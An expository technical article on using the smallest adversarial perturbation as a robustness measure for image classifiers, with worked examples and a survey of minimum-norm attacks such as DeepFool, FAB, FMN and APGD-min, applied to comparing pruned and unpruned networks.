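# The smallest adversarial perturbation as a measure of robustness, and its use in comparing pruned and unpruned neural networks

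## The smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer, and what pruning removes

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The size of the smallest such change, or perturbation, measures a network's robustness at a given input, with a larger size meaning greater robustness. Researchers have used this measure since 2013, mostly on image classifiers. They can use it to compare a neural network with a pruned copy, from which engineers have removed some of the weights to save memory and computation. Pruning often leaves accuracy on ordinary test images unchanged but may still affect robustness, which researchers can measure by comparing the smallest perturbations for the two networks.

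### Images, scores and the size of a change

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a number for each class, called a logit, and picking the class with the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual last step, softmax, which turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that sum to one and can be treated as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the answer. The logit gap is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another.

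To a network, a grey-scale image is a list of pixel intensities, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Take a toy image of four pixels with intensities (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8), and suppose someone alters it to (0.44, 0.38, 0.42, 0.76). The perturbation, written δ, is the difference: (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, −0.04). How big is it? There are four common answers:

- L0 counts the coordinates that changed, here 4. (It is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was.)
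- L1 adds up the absolute changes, here 0.36.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, here 0.2.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any coordinate, here 0.16.

The choice of norm matters because the smallest perturbation looks different under each one. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the perturbation spreads over all the pixels as the norm approaches L-infinity and concentrates on a few as it approaches L1. None of these norms matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to pick a best one.

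A perturbation found by search does far more damage than random noise of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Franceschi and colleagues explain this difference by showing that, for a typical linear classifier, random noise has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for an MNIST digit.

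### The minimum distance

The minimum distance of an input x with correct class y is the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$d_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class j, n is the number of coordinates, and p specifies the norm. The first condition requires at least one wrong class to have a logit at least as high as that of the correct class. The second keeps every pixel within its valid range, so that the altered input is still an image. If the network already misclassifies x, then δ = 0 meets both conditions and the distance is zero. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) states this convention.

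Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in nearly this form in 2013, in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They fixed a target label, which could be arbitrary, and looked for the smallest change, measured by L2 length, that would produce it while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel.

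Two papers used the distance to measure how robust classifiers are. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defined a classifier's robustness as the average distance from the data points to its decision boundary. It related this average to an older quantity, the margin of a support vector machine, which is the *smallest* distance from any training point to the boundary. Then Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dropped the target label and called the length of the smallest label-changing perturbation "the robustness" of the classifier at a given point. They also introduced a search method fast enough for the large networks of the time.

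Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' definition differs from the one above in two ways that matter for later comparisons. They measure the smallest change that alters the network's predicted label, whether or not that label is correct, so an image the network already misclassifies still has a positive distance. They also leave out the pixel limits, which can increase the distance but not reduce it, because they only rule out perturbations.

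Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is a non-convex problem, NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and that exact methods require too much computation on large, normally trained networks. In practice, an attack algorithm searches for a small perturbation, which may be larger than the true minimum but never smaller.

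### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly in a line or two of algebra, and much of the intuition about deep networks comes from this case. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the classifier computes a single score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, where w contains one weight per pixel and b is an offset. The score is the logit of A minus the logit of B, so a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero.

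Adding δ to the image changes the score by $w^\top \delta$, so reaching the boundary requires $w^\top \delta = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w^\top \delta|$ is at most $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$. Any δ that reaches the boundary therefore has an L2 length of at least

$$d_2(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2},$$

and the perturbation $\delta^* = -f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$ attains exactly this length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same formula and its geometry: the best move is straight towards the boundary, along w.

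If the toy classifier has weights (4, −2, 2, 1) and offset −2.6, the image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8) scores 2.4 − 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 2.6 = 1.0, so it belongs to class A. The weight vector has length √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so the image's distance from the decision boundary is 1.0/5 = 0.2. The perturbation measured earlier has exactly this length and brings the score to zero.

For other norms the numerator stays and the divisor changes. The general rule is

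$$d_p(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where the q-norm is the *dual norm* of the p-norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the result to Melachrinoudis (1997), and Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, prove it in a few lines by putting Hölder's inequality where Cauchy–Schwarz stood above. The derivation in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) shows why the dual norm turns up at all. It is by definition the most that a perturbation of size one can change the score. The distance is then the score that has to go, divided by the score that each unit of perturbation can remove.

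The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other. In the toy case, the L1 norm of the weights is 9, so the L-infinity distance is 1/9, or about 0.11. Every pixel moves by that amount in the direction that pushes the network toward a different answer. The largest weight is 4, so the L1 distance is 1/4, or 0.25, and only the first pixel changes. The L0 count has no dual norm, but here changing one pixel is enough.

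The rule ignores the limits on pixel values, which can make the smallest perturbation larger. Suppose the first pixel stood at 0.1 instead of 0.6, with the offset adjusted so that the score was still 1.0. Lowering that pixel to black would remove only 0.4 from the score. Removing the other 0.6 would require a total change of 0.3 in pixels with a weight of 2 in absolute value, so the L1 distance would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. A common shortcut is to ignore the limits and clip the result into range afterwards, but this can leave the image short of the decision boundary. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) includes the limits in the optimization problem, which for a linear classifier remains convex and quick to solve.

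With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary, and the size of the smallest perturbation is the distance to the nearest one. Croce and colleagues write this distance as the minimum, over rival classes $s$, of the score difference between the correct class $c$ and $s$, divided by $\|w_c - w_s\|_q$. The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 1 with a divisor of 2 is at distance 0.5, while a class that trails by 2 with a divisor of 8 is at distance 0.25.

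Some of this carries over to deep networks. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. Croce and colleagues prove that if the decision boundary computed from an input's own region is closer to the input than the region's edge is, the linear formula gives the exact minimum distance for the whole network. In ordinarily trained networks, the regions are too small for this to help much. When they trained networks to have larger regions, the formula gave the exact distance for up to 99% of test points, depending on the data set.

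### From distances to the robustness curve

The main alternative is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation no larger than a budget ε fixed in advance. Which of two classifiers scores higher can depend on the choice of ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives an example. At budget ε, one classifier fails on half the inputs and the other on none. At 2ε, the first still fails on half, but the second fails on all of them.

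The ranking of real networks can also change with the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for models from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks robust image classifiers at one reference budget per norm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 17 defended networks shifted by at least five places under L2. On the larger images of ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under L-infinity.

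Minimum distances avoid the choice, because they already contain the answer for every budget. A network withstands all perturbations up to size ε at an input exactly when the minimum distance of that input exceeds ε. So for n test inputs

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d_p(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The robustness curve plots this quantity against ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting this curve instead of results at isolated budgets, and Scionis and colleagues use the formula in this form. For example, a second toy image, (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), belongs to class B. It scores −0.8, so its L2 distance to the decision boundary is 0.16. The curve for the two toy images is at 100% for budgets below 0.16, at 50% from there until 0.2, and at zero afterwards. In general, the curve starts at ordinary test accuracy because inputs that the network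 already gets wrong have distance zero.

Croce and Hein also point out that one run of a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, gives robust accuracy at every threshold, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to be run again for each one. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, likewise describe robustness as a function of the budget as the more complete evaluation. The curve an attack produces may overestimate robust accuracy, because the perturbations it finds may be larger than the smallest ones that exist.

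Robust accuracy at a single budget doesn't determine the size of each input's smallest adversarial perturbation, because it gives only the number of inputs on either side of one threshold. Distances in one norm also don't determine the robust accuracy curve in another. An L-infinity distance can be as large as the L2 distance or up to √n times smaller, where n is the number of input dimensions. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that is a 28-fold range.

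Two further properties make the distance useful for comparing networks. Each input has its own distance, so one can compare the distances for the same image in the full and pruned networks to see whether the boundary came closer. The distance is also measured in the space of images, so it does not depend on how the network scales its outputs. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the logit gap ten times larger but, as Croce and Hein note, changes no decisions or adversarial examples. A raw logit gap would be a poor measure of the effect of pruning, because pruning may well change the scale of the outputs.

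### What pruning removes

A trained network may have millions of weights, many of them unnecessary. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites reports that pruning can remove more than 90% of the connections in a well-trained network with no loss of accuracy.

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. The zeros save storage, but the weight matrices keep their shape, so computation is faster only if the software or hardware can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network) or layers. This leaves a smaller network that runs faster without special software or hardware, but removing as many weights this way without losing accuracy is usually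 harder.

The most common pruning rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, ranked either across the whole network or within each layer. The rationale is that a small weight adds little to the sums it is part of. This is a rule of thumb, since the contribution also depends on the value the weight multiplies. Accuracy tends to fall when many weights are removed at once, and engineers recover it by fine-tuning, which means training the remaining weights further while keeping the removed ones at zero. Many alternate between pruning a little and fine-tuning until they reach the sparsity they want.

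None of these steps uses adversarial examples, whereas adversarial training trains the network on them so that it learns to resist them. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version in 2013, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) called this impractical at the time because every round needed an optimisation that took a lot of computation. Now, each training step usually runs a fixed-budget attack on the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. This makes networks much more robust, though still far from fully robust, and usually reduces their accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Pintor and colleagues used in 2021, an early adversarially trained one kept 44.0% accuracy under L-infinity changes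 of 8/255 in the best evaluation then available, and a later one, trained with extra data, kept 59.5%.

### Why unchanged accuracy does not settle the matter

Test accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each input falls, not on how far it is from the boundary. The toy classifier shows how pruning can change the distances while preserving accuracy. Its smallest weight is the 1 on the fourth pixel, so magnitude pruning removes that weight, and the length of the weight vector drops from 5 to about 4.9. The table shows how pruning affects both images, and then how a minimal fine-tuning affects them by adjusting only the offset, from −2.6 to −1.8.

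| Toy classifier | Class A image: score | L2 distance | Class B image: score | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | 0.200 | −0.8 | 0.160 |
| Pruned | 0.2 | 0.041 | −1.6 | 0.327 |
| Pruned, offset adjusted | 1.0 | 0.204 | −0.8 | 0.163 |

Accuracy is 100% in every row, so checking only accuracy would not reveal that the distances changed. Pruning alone cut one distance to a fifth and doubled the other, and the adjustment then left both slightly larger than they were in the dense classifier.

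In real networks too, robustness can't be inferred from accuracy alone. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured six networks and reported the average L2 size of the perturbations their attack found, as a fraction of the image's L2 length. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet (31.3% against 42.6%), but its average relative perturbation was smaller (0.0019 against 0.0027). The more accurate of two CIFAR-10 networks also had the smaller perturbation, while on MNIST the more accurate network had the larger one. In the 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, the largest distortion, 0.14 per pixel, was for a heavily regularised linear classifier that got 20% of the test digits wrong, while a network with 1.64% error needed only 0.058. These are old networks that differ in design as well as accuracy, so the results don't show how pruning affects robustness.

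Pruning a network without reducing its accuracy could make it either less or more robust. With fewer weights, the network has less capacity to shape its decision boundary, and it may keep typical images on the right side only by letting the boundary run closer to many of them. On the other hand, an adversary can still exploit weights that contribute nothing to accuracy, and a sparser network's output may change less when its input changes slightly. Guo and colleagues began from a version of this second argument, appealing to Occam's razor.

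In the linear formula, removing weights tends to shrink the divisor, the sensitivity of the score, which lengthens the distance. It can also shrink the score, which shortens the distance. The net effect depends on the weights removed, the fine-tuning that follows and the input, so we cannot determine by argument alone whether pruning makes a network more or less robust. Guo and colleagues surveyed experiments that others had run at the same time as theirs and found that two studies, one by Wang and co-authors and the other by Ye and co-authors, had reached opposite conclusions.

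## How to find the smallest perturbation for one input

The formula for a linear classifier divides the logit gap by the length of a weight vector, and it is exact because that vector is the same for every image. In a deep network, the nearest equivalent is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the pixels, which changes from image to image. The gradient at one image therefore describes the decision boundary only if the network stays roughly linear between the image and the boundary. The boundary may curve or have several separate parts at different distances from the image.

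A ReLU network is linear within each small region of its input space, so in principle one could solve the linear problem in every region and keep the smallest perturbation. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with 400 units has up to 2⁴⁰⁰ regions to check. An attack algorithm instead starts from the image, follows gradients until the network's classification changes, and then tries to shrink the perturbation.

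Nearly all the computation goes into forward and backward passes. A forward pass computes the logits of an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient of one quantity, such as a logit gap, with respect to every pixel. The backward pass requires the network's weights, which anyone comparing their own dense and pruned networks will have.

A well-run search ends at a local optimum, a point on the boundary from which no small move along the boundary shortens the perturbation. An algorithm can check whether it has reached such a point, but another part of the boundary may still be closer to the input. The methods below differ mainly in how they reach the boundary and how much computation they then use to get closer to the input.

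### DeepFool

The DeepFool algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. Compute all the logits at the current image, and the gradient of each.
2. For every rival class, divide the correct class's lead by the length of the difference between the two gradients. This estimates the distance to that rival's boundary.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, as if the network were linear.
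4. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise return to the first step from the new point.

Take an image with two pixels, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The correct class leads rival A by 2.0, and the gradient of A's logit minus the gradient of the correct logit is (3, 4). The correct class leads rival B by only 1.5, and the gradient difference for B is (1, 0). The estimated L2 distances are

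$$\frac{2.0}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 0.4 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{1^2+0^2}} = 1.5 \quad\text{for B}.$$

Although B's score is closer, its boundary is farther away, because a change to the image closes the gap to A five times as fast. DeepFool therefore steps towards A. The step is (2.0/25) × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4.

For other norms, the divisor is again the dual norm of the gradient difference. Under L-infinity, the distance to A is 2.0/(3 + 4) = 2/7, or about 0.29, and both pixels move by that amount. Under L1, it is 2.0/4 = 0.5, and only the second pixel moves. The distance to B is 1.5 under every norm because its gradient difference has only one nonzero entry.

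If the network were linear, the search would end here. Suppose instead that after the first step the correct class still leads A by 0.2, and the gradient difference for A is now (0, 2). The second step is then (0, 0.1), which brings the total perturbation to (0.24, 0.42), with length 0.48. DeepFool multiplies this total by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary, then stops. Based on the latest gradient, the boundary near this point is the line where the second pixel has risen by 0.42. The shortest perturbation from the original image to that line is (0, 0.42), so the change of 0.24 to the first pixel was unnecessary.

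Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. But it is fast, and typically needed fewer than three steps. In their 2015 tests on an MNIST network, the average perturbation was 0.20 of the image's length and took 110 milliseconds to find. The method Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 gave an average of 0.25 and took more than four seconds. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, took 20 milliseconds but gave an average of 1.0 when the step was just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

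Later attacks found much smaller perturbations on some networks than DeepFool, which had looked accurate compared with the other two methods. Older robustness figures based on DeepFool alone may therefore be far too high.

### Staying close to the original image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2019, corrects the wasted movement. At each step it linearises the network, as DeepFool does, and picks the class whose estimated boundary is nearest. It then computes two points on that boundary, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original image. The next image is a weighted average of the two.

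In the example these points are (0.24, 0.42) and (0, 0.42), written as changes from the original image. The weight on the second point is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{\text{distance from current image}}{\text{distance from current image} + \text{distance from original image}},\ \alpha_{\max}\right).$$

The two distances are 0.1 and 0.42, which gives a ratio of 0.19. Croce and Hein capped α at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the linear estimate is made at the current image and becomes less reliable further from it. With the cap, the average is (0.216, 0.42), whose length is 0.47. This is only slightly shorter than DeepFool's 0.48, but FAB keeps searching after it reaches the boundary. When the network's answer changes, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back towards the original, which here reduces the length to about 0.43, and continues from there. Over many steps, the search moves along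 the boundary towards the original image. At the end, FAB uses three more forward passes to look for the point where the line between the original image and the best adversarial example crosses the boundary.

FAB also applies the pixel limits when it computes the two boundary points, whereas DeepFool applies them only afterwards, by clipping the result. FAB has no step size to tune. It can restart from random points near the image, at a distance of half the size of the smallest perturbation found so far, and extra restarts often find a smaller one.

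Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 budgets each. Averaged over the 30 cases, DeepFool gave a robust accuracy of 56.1%, and FAB with 100 restarts gave 35.6%. The lower figure is more accurate because an attack can only overestimate robust accuracy. In the worst case, DeepFool's estimate was 91.4 percentage points above that of the best attack. FAB's average perturbation was also no larger than its competitors' in 16 of 18 comparisons.

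A step of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass has to cover every class, so it is slow and uses a lot of memory on a data set such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein also propose a version that considers only one likely rival class per run. Its time and memory use do not grow with the number of classes, but it can miss a nearer boundary with a class it leaves out.

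### Putting a price on size

Carlini and Wagner took a different route in 2016, turning the constrained problem into an ordinary minimisation. They pick a target class t and minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\right).$$

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes, and it is zero once the target class scores highest. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

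The two-pixel example shows the effect of c. If we treat the network as linear, take A as the target and move a distance s in the direction (3, 4), the lead of the correct class is 2 − 5s, which reaches zero at the boundary, s = 0.4. Up to that point the objective is s² + c(2 − 5s), and setting its derivative to zero gives s = 2.5c. With c = 0.1 the minimum is at s = 0.25, short of the boundary, so the attack fails. For any c of 0.16 or more, the minimum is exactly on the boundary.

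In a deep network, a large c can lead gradient descent to a distant part of the boundary, although in theory it should be harmless. The early steps move the input toward the target class with almost no regard for the perturbation's size. When Carlini and Wagner varied c on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, and the perturbations grew with c. They therefore search for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. For 70% of the images they tested, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest size obtainable with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

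The method takes a lot of computation because c has to be found separately for each image and target. In their evaluation, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each. Every step takes one forward and one backward pass, so a single target class requires 200,000 of each. Finding the smallest perturbation towards any wrong class means repeating the search for every target and keeping the smallest result. Shorter runs are possible, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the final value.

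They also tested seven versions of the second term. The average L2 size of the perturbation for the easiest target on MNIST was 1.94 with the logit gap and 2.46 with cross-entropy, the loss most networks are trained on. Cross-entropy uses probabilities, which hardly change with small changes to the input when the network is confident, so c must be huge at the start and is then much too large near the boundary. Most later attacks that aim for small perturbations use the logit gap for a similar reason.

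Carlini and Wagner keep pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each altered pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Stored images allow only 256 intensities, and rounding to these can undo a very small perturbation. If the attack no longer works after rounding, they adjust one pixel at a time until it does.

### Moving a radius in and out

Fixed-budget attacks avoid the constant c by keeping the perturbation inside a ball of fixed radius. The standard attack of this kind, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step that makes the wrong answer more likely. If the step leaves the perturbation outside the ball, PGD moves it to the nearest point of the ball. A minimum-norm attack can use the same method but change the radius during the search.

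*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced such an attack, called DDN. The gradient determines the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length. The radius shrinks for the next step if the network misclassifies the current image and grows otherwise. DDN rescales the perturbation to exactly this radius at each step. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the user chooses the starting radius and the number of steps.

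DDN follows the gradient of cross-entropy, which mixes the rival classes in proportion to their probabilities. If A and B are the only rivals in the two-pixel example, the first direction is about (0.76, 0.65), between the directions of A and B. DDN works only for L2. Pintor and colleagues explain that constant rescaling hinders exploration of nearby perturbations in the other norms, especially the sparse ones.

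Their own attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), extends the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. It alternates between two updates:

- The radius. Until the attack has found an adversarial example, the radius is the current size of the perturbation plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, which is the logit gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient. After that, the radius shrinks by a small percentage when the current image is adversarial and grows by a small percentage when it is not. Whenever it shrinks the radius, the algorithm also makes it no larger than the best perturbation so far.
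- The perturbation. It moves along the gradient of the logit gap, and the algorithm then projects it onto the ball and clips it to valid pixel values.

Both the percentage and the step size decline over the run, so that the image oscillates across the boundary in ever smaller movements.

The logit gap involves only the highest-scoring rival, here B, so with a linear network FMN's first radius is 1.5, nearly four times the minimum distance. A step of length 1 towards B leads to (1, 0). The correct class still leads B by 0.5, but the step has also raised A by 3, so A now exceeds the correct class by 1.0. FMN records a perturbation of size 1.0, reduces the radius to 1.0 and takes its next gradient from A. The next step, scaled back to the radius, gives (0.89, 0.45), which is much closer to the best direction. If the radius falls by 5% at a time, 18 reductions bring it from 1.0 to the minimum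 of 0.4.

This recovery depends on A's boundary lying in the path towards B. If A's gradient difference were (−3, 4), the distance to A would still be 0.4, but moving towards B would make A less likely. FMN would then reach B's boundary at 1.5 and stay there. DeepFool and FAB would go straight to A because they compare the distances to all the wrong classes. FMN can avoid this mistake with separate runs that each target one likely wrong class, but this takes more computation.

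### How the sizes compare

In 2021, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with FAB, the penalty method, DDN and the Brendel–Bethge attack. The last of these starts from an image the network misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. They used 1,000 test images per data set and allowed each attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run. For every image, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times with different settings or starting points and kept the smallest perturbation. The table gives the median L2 size of these perturbations when any wrong class counts as a success. Images misclassified before the attack count as zero, and failed attacks count as infinity.

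| Network | FAB | Penalty method | Brendel–Bethge | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained on L-infinity attacks | 1.36 | 4.22 | 1.34 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained with provable bounds | 2.97 | – | 1.61 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

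On the ordinary MNIST network, the largest median is only 6% above the smallest. On the MNIST network trained on L-infinity attacks, the penalty method's median is more than three times FMN's. On the one trained with provable bounds, FAB's median is nearly four times DDN's. Pintor and colleagues suggest that FMN does worse than DDN on that last network because the gradients there are noisy and the region around the original image is flat. If pruning changed a network's gradients in a similar way, a weak attack could make the network's robustness appear to change when it had not.

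The attacks did less well when Pintor and colleagues chose one setting for the whole test set instead of the best run for each image. Under L2, DDN then had the smallest median perturbation on the ordinary MNIST network (1.47 against FMN's 1.61) and on the one trained with provable bounds (1.15 against 1.56), while FMN had the smallest on the MNIST network trained on L-infinity attacks (1.42 against 2.01). FAB failed most strikingly under L1. On the MNIST network trained on L-infinity attacks, its median rose from 3.08 to 225.7, while FMN's rose from 2.95 to 4.18.

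Under L-infinity, the attacks mostly agreed. FAB, Brendel–Bethge and FMN gave medians of 0.033, 0.032 and 0.032 on the CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks. Under L1, the medians on the same network differed widely, at 4.79 for FAB, 3.75 for Brendel–Bethge and 3.04 for FMN.

FMN was also quick. For L2 on that network, it took 28 queries to get within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000, compared with 13 for DDN, 18 for FAB and 67 for the penalty method. Each query took 84 milliseconds with FAB, because it computes gradients for all ten classes, and 24 to 26 milliseconds with the other three methods.

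### Changing as few pixels as possible

Minimizing L0 requires different methods because L0 counts the changed pixels, and a count has no useful gradient. Changing a pixel adds 1 to the count whether the change is 0.001 or 0.5, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to leave alone.

Carlini and Wagner narrow down the set of changed pixels by elimination. They run their L2 attack, find the pixels whose changes contribute little to the result, restore those pixels to their original values and fix them there. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the attack fails. The last successful set has no obviously unnecessary pixels, but a smaller set may exist, because an early step can eliminate a pixel that a better solution needs. FMN more simply keeps only the largest changes, as many as the current radius allows.

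SparseFool builds on DeepFool. It approximates the nearby decision boundary with a flat surface and looks for a perturbation that reaches the surface by changing few pixels. To do this, it solves the L1 problem, changing the most influential pixel first and moving to the next when that one reaches black or white. If the classification has not changed, SparseFool makes a new flat approximation and repeats the search. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, describes the method as very fast and reports that the altered pixels tend to coincide with meaningful features of the image.

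Like DeepFool, SparseFool is fast but can miss smaller perturbations. In Croce and Hein's L1 comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 64.5% according to SparseFool and 29.5% according to FAB with 100 restarts. SparseFool is designed to change few pixels quickly, so a test of total L1 size is not entirely fair to it, but the difference is too large to trust SparseFool for measuring L1 distances.

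Sigma-zero, a more recent attack specifically for L0, replaces the count with a differentiable function that is close to 1 for a sizeable change and close to 0 for a tiny one. The algorithm also resets very small changes to zero during the search so that the final perturbation is sparse.

### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one

Researchers have worked extensively on fixed-budget attacks, and in 2026 Scionis and colleagues adapted one of the best, Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), to search for small perturbations. The original APGD is a version of PGD that controls its own step size and works at one budget at a time.

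The new version, APGD-min, keeps the gradient steps and lets the radius vary for each image:

1. It sets the first radius with the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.
2. After a successful step it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far. After an unsuccessful one it expands the radius.
3. It scales the step size with the radius, so that a smaller ball comes with smaller steps.
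4. At set checkpoints it halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example.

The radius rule comes from FMN. For L1, APGD-min also does what the L1 version of APGD does: it changes only some of the pixels at each step, and it projects onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the size limit and the pixel limits. Projecting onto the size limit first and then clipping to the pixel limits, as FMN does, can give a different and less efficient point.

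Scionis and colleagues tested APGD-min as part of attack ensembles, which run several attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation. Their results therefore don't show how much smaller APGD-min's perturbations are than FMN's in a direct comparison.

### Choosing a norm and an attack

A pruned network's measured robustness can depend on the norm, so the norm should match the kind of change of interest. L-infinity suits faint changes across the whole image, and L0 suits changes of any strength to a few pixels. L2 lies between them and has the widest choice of algorithms. For colour images, an L0 result depends on whether a pixel that changes in all three colour channels counts once or three times.

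When no single kind of change is clearly the most relevant, it is safer to measure the perturbation under at least two norms. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their whole robustness curves. The network that ranked first under L-infinity, which was trained on L-infinity attacks, ranked 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

The table lists the practical differences between the attacks. It omits the extra forward passes at the end of each FAB run.

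| Attack | Norms | Passes per step | What to tune | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | L1, L2, L-infinity | 1 forward, gradients for all classes | Almost nothing | Stops at the first crossing, too far away |
| FAB | L1, L2, L-infinity | 2 forward, 1 backward for all classes | Restarts, cap on α, overshoot | Slow with many classes; unreliable L1 sizes with one setting |
| Penalty method | L0, L2, L-infinity | 1 forward, 1 backward | c for each image and target | Poor c or too few steps |
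| DDN | L2 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Starting radius, number of steps | Weak gradients when the network is very confident |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L-infinity | 1 forward, 1 backward | Step sizes, starting point | Settles on the wrong rival's boundary |
| SparseFool | Few pixels, through L1 | Gradients for all classes | Little | Perturbations far from the smallest |
| Sigma-zero | L0 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Restarts, target classes | A single run settles on too many pixels |
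| APGD-min | L1, L2, L-infinity | 1 forward, 1 backward | Loss, restarts | A single run settles on a distant boundary |

Scionis and colleagues provide the most recent evidence on which attack to choose. They built ensembles using a greedy procedure that divided 12,000 forward and backward passes per image among a pool of attacks, favouring those that most improved the results on 17 robustly trained networks. The procedure allocated 8,500 passes to sigma-zero for L0, and 9,000 to APGD-min for L1. For L-infinity, it allocated 7,500 to APGD-min, 1,000 to FMN and the rest to a primal-dual method.

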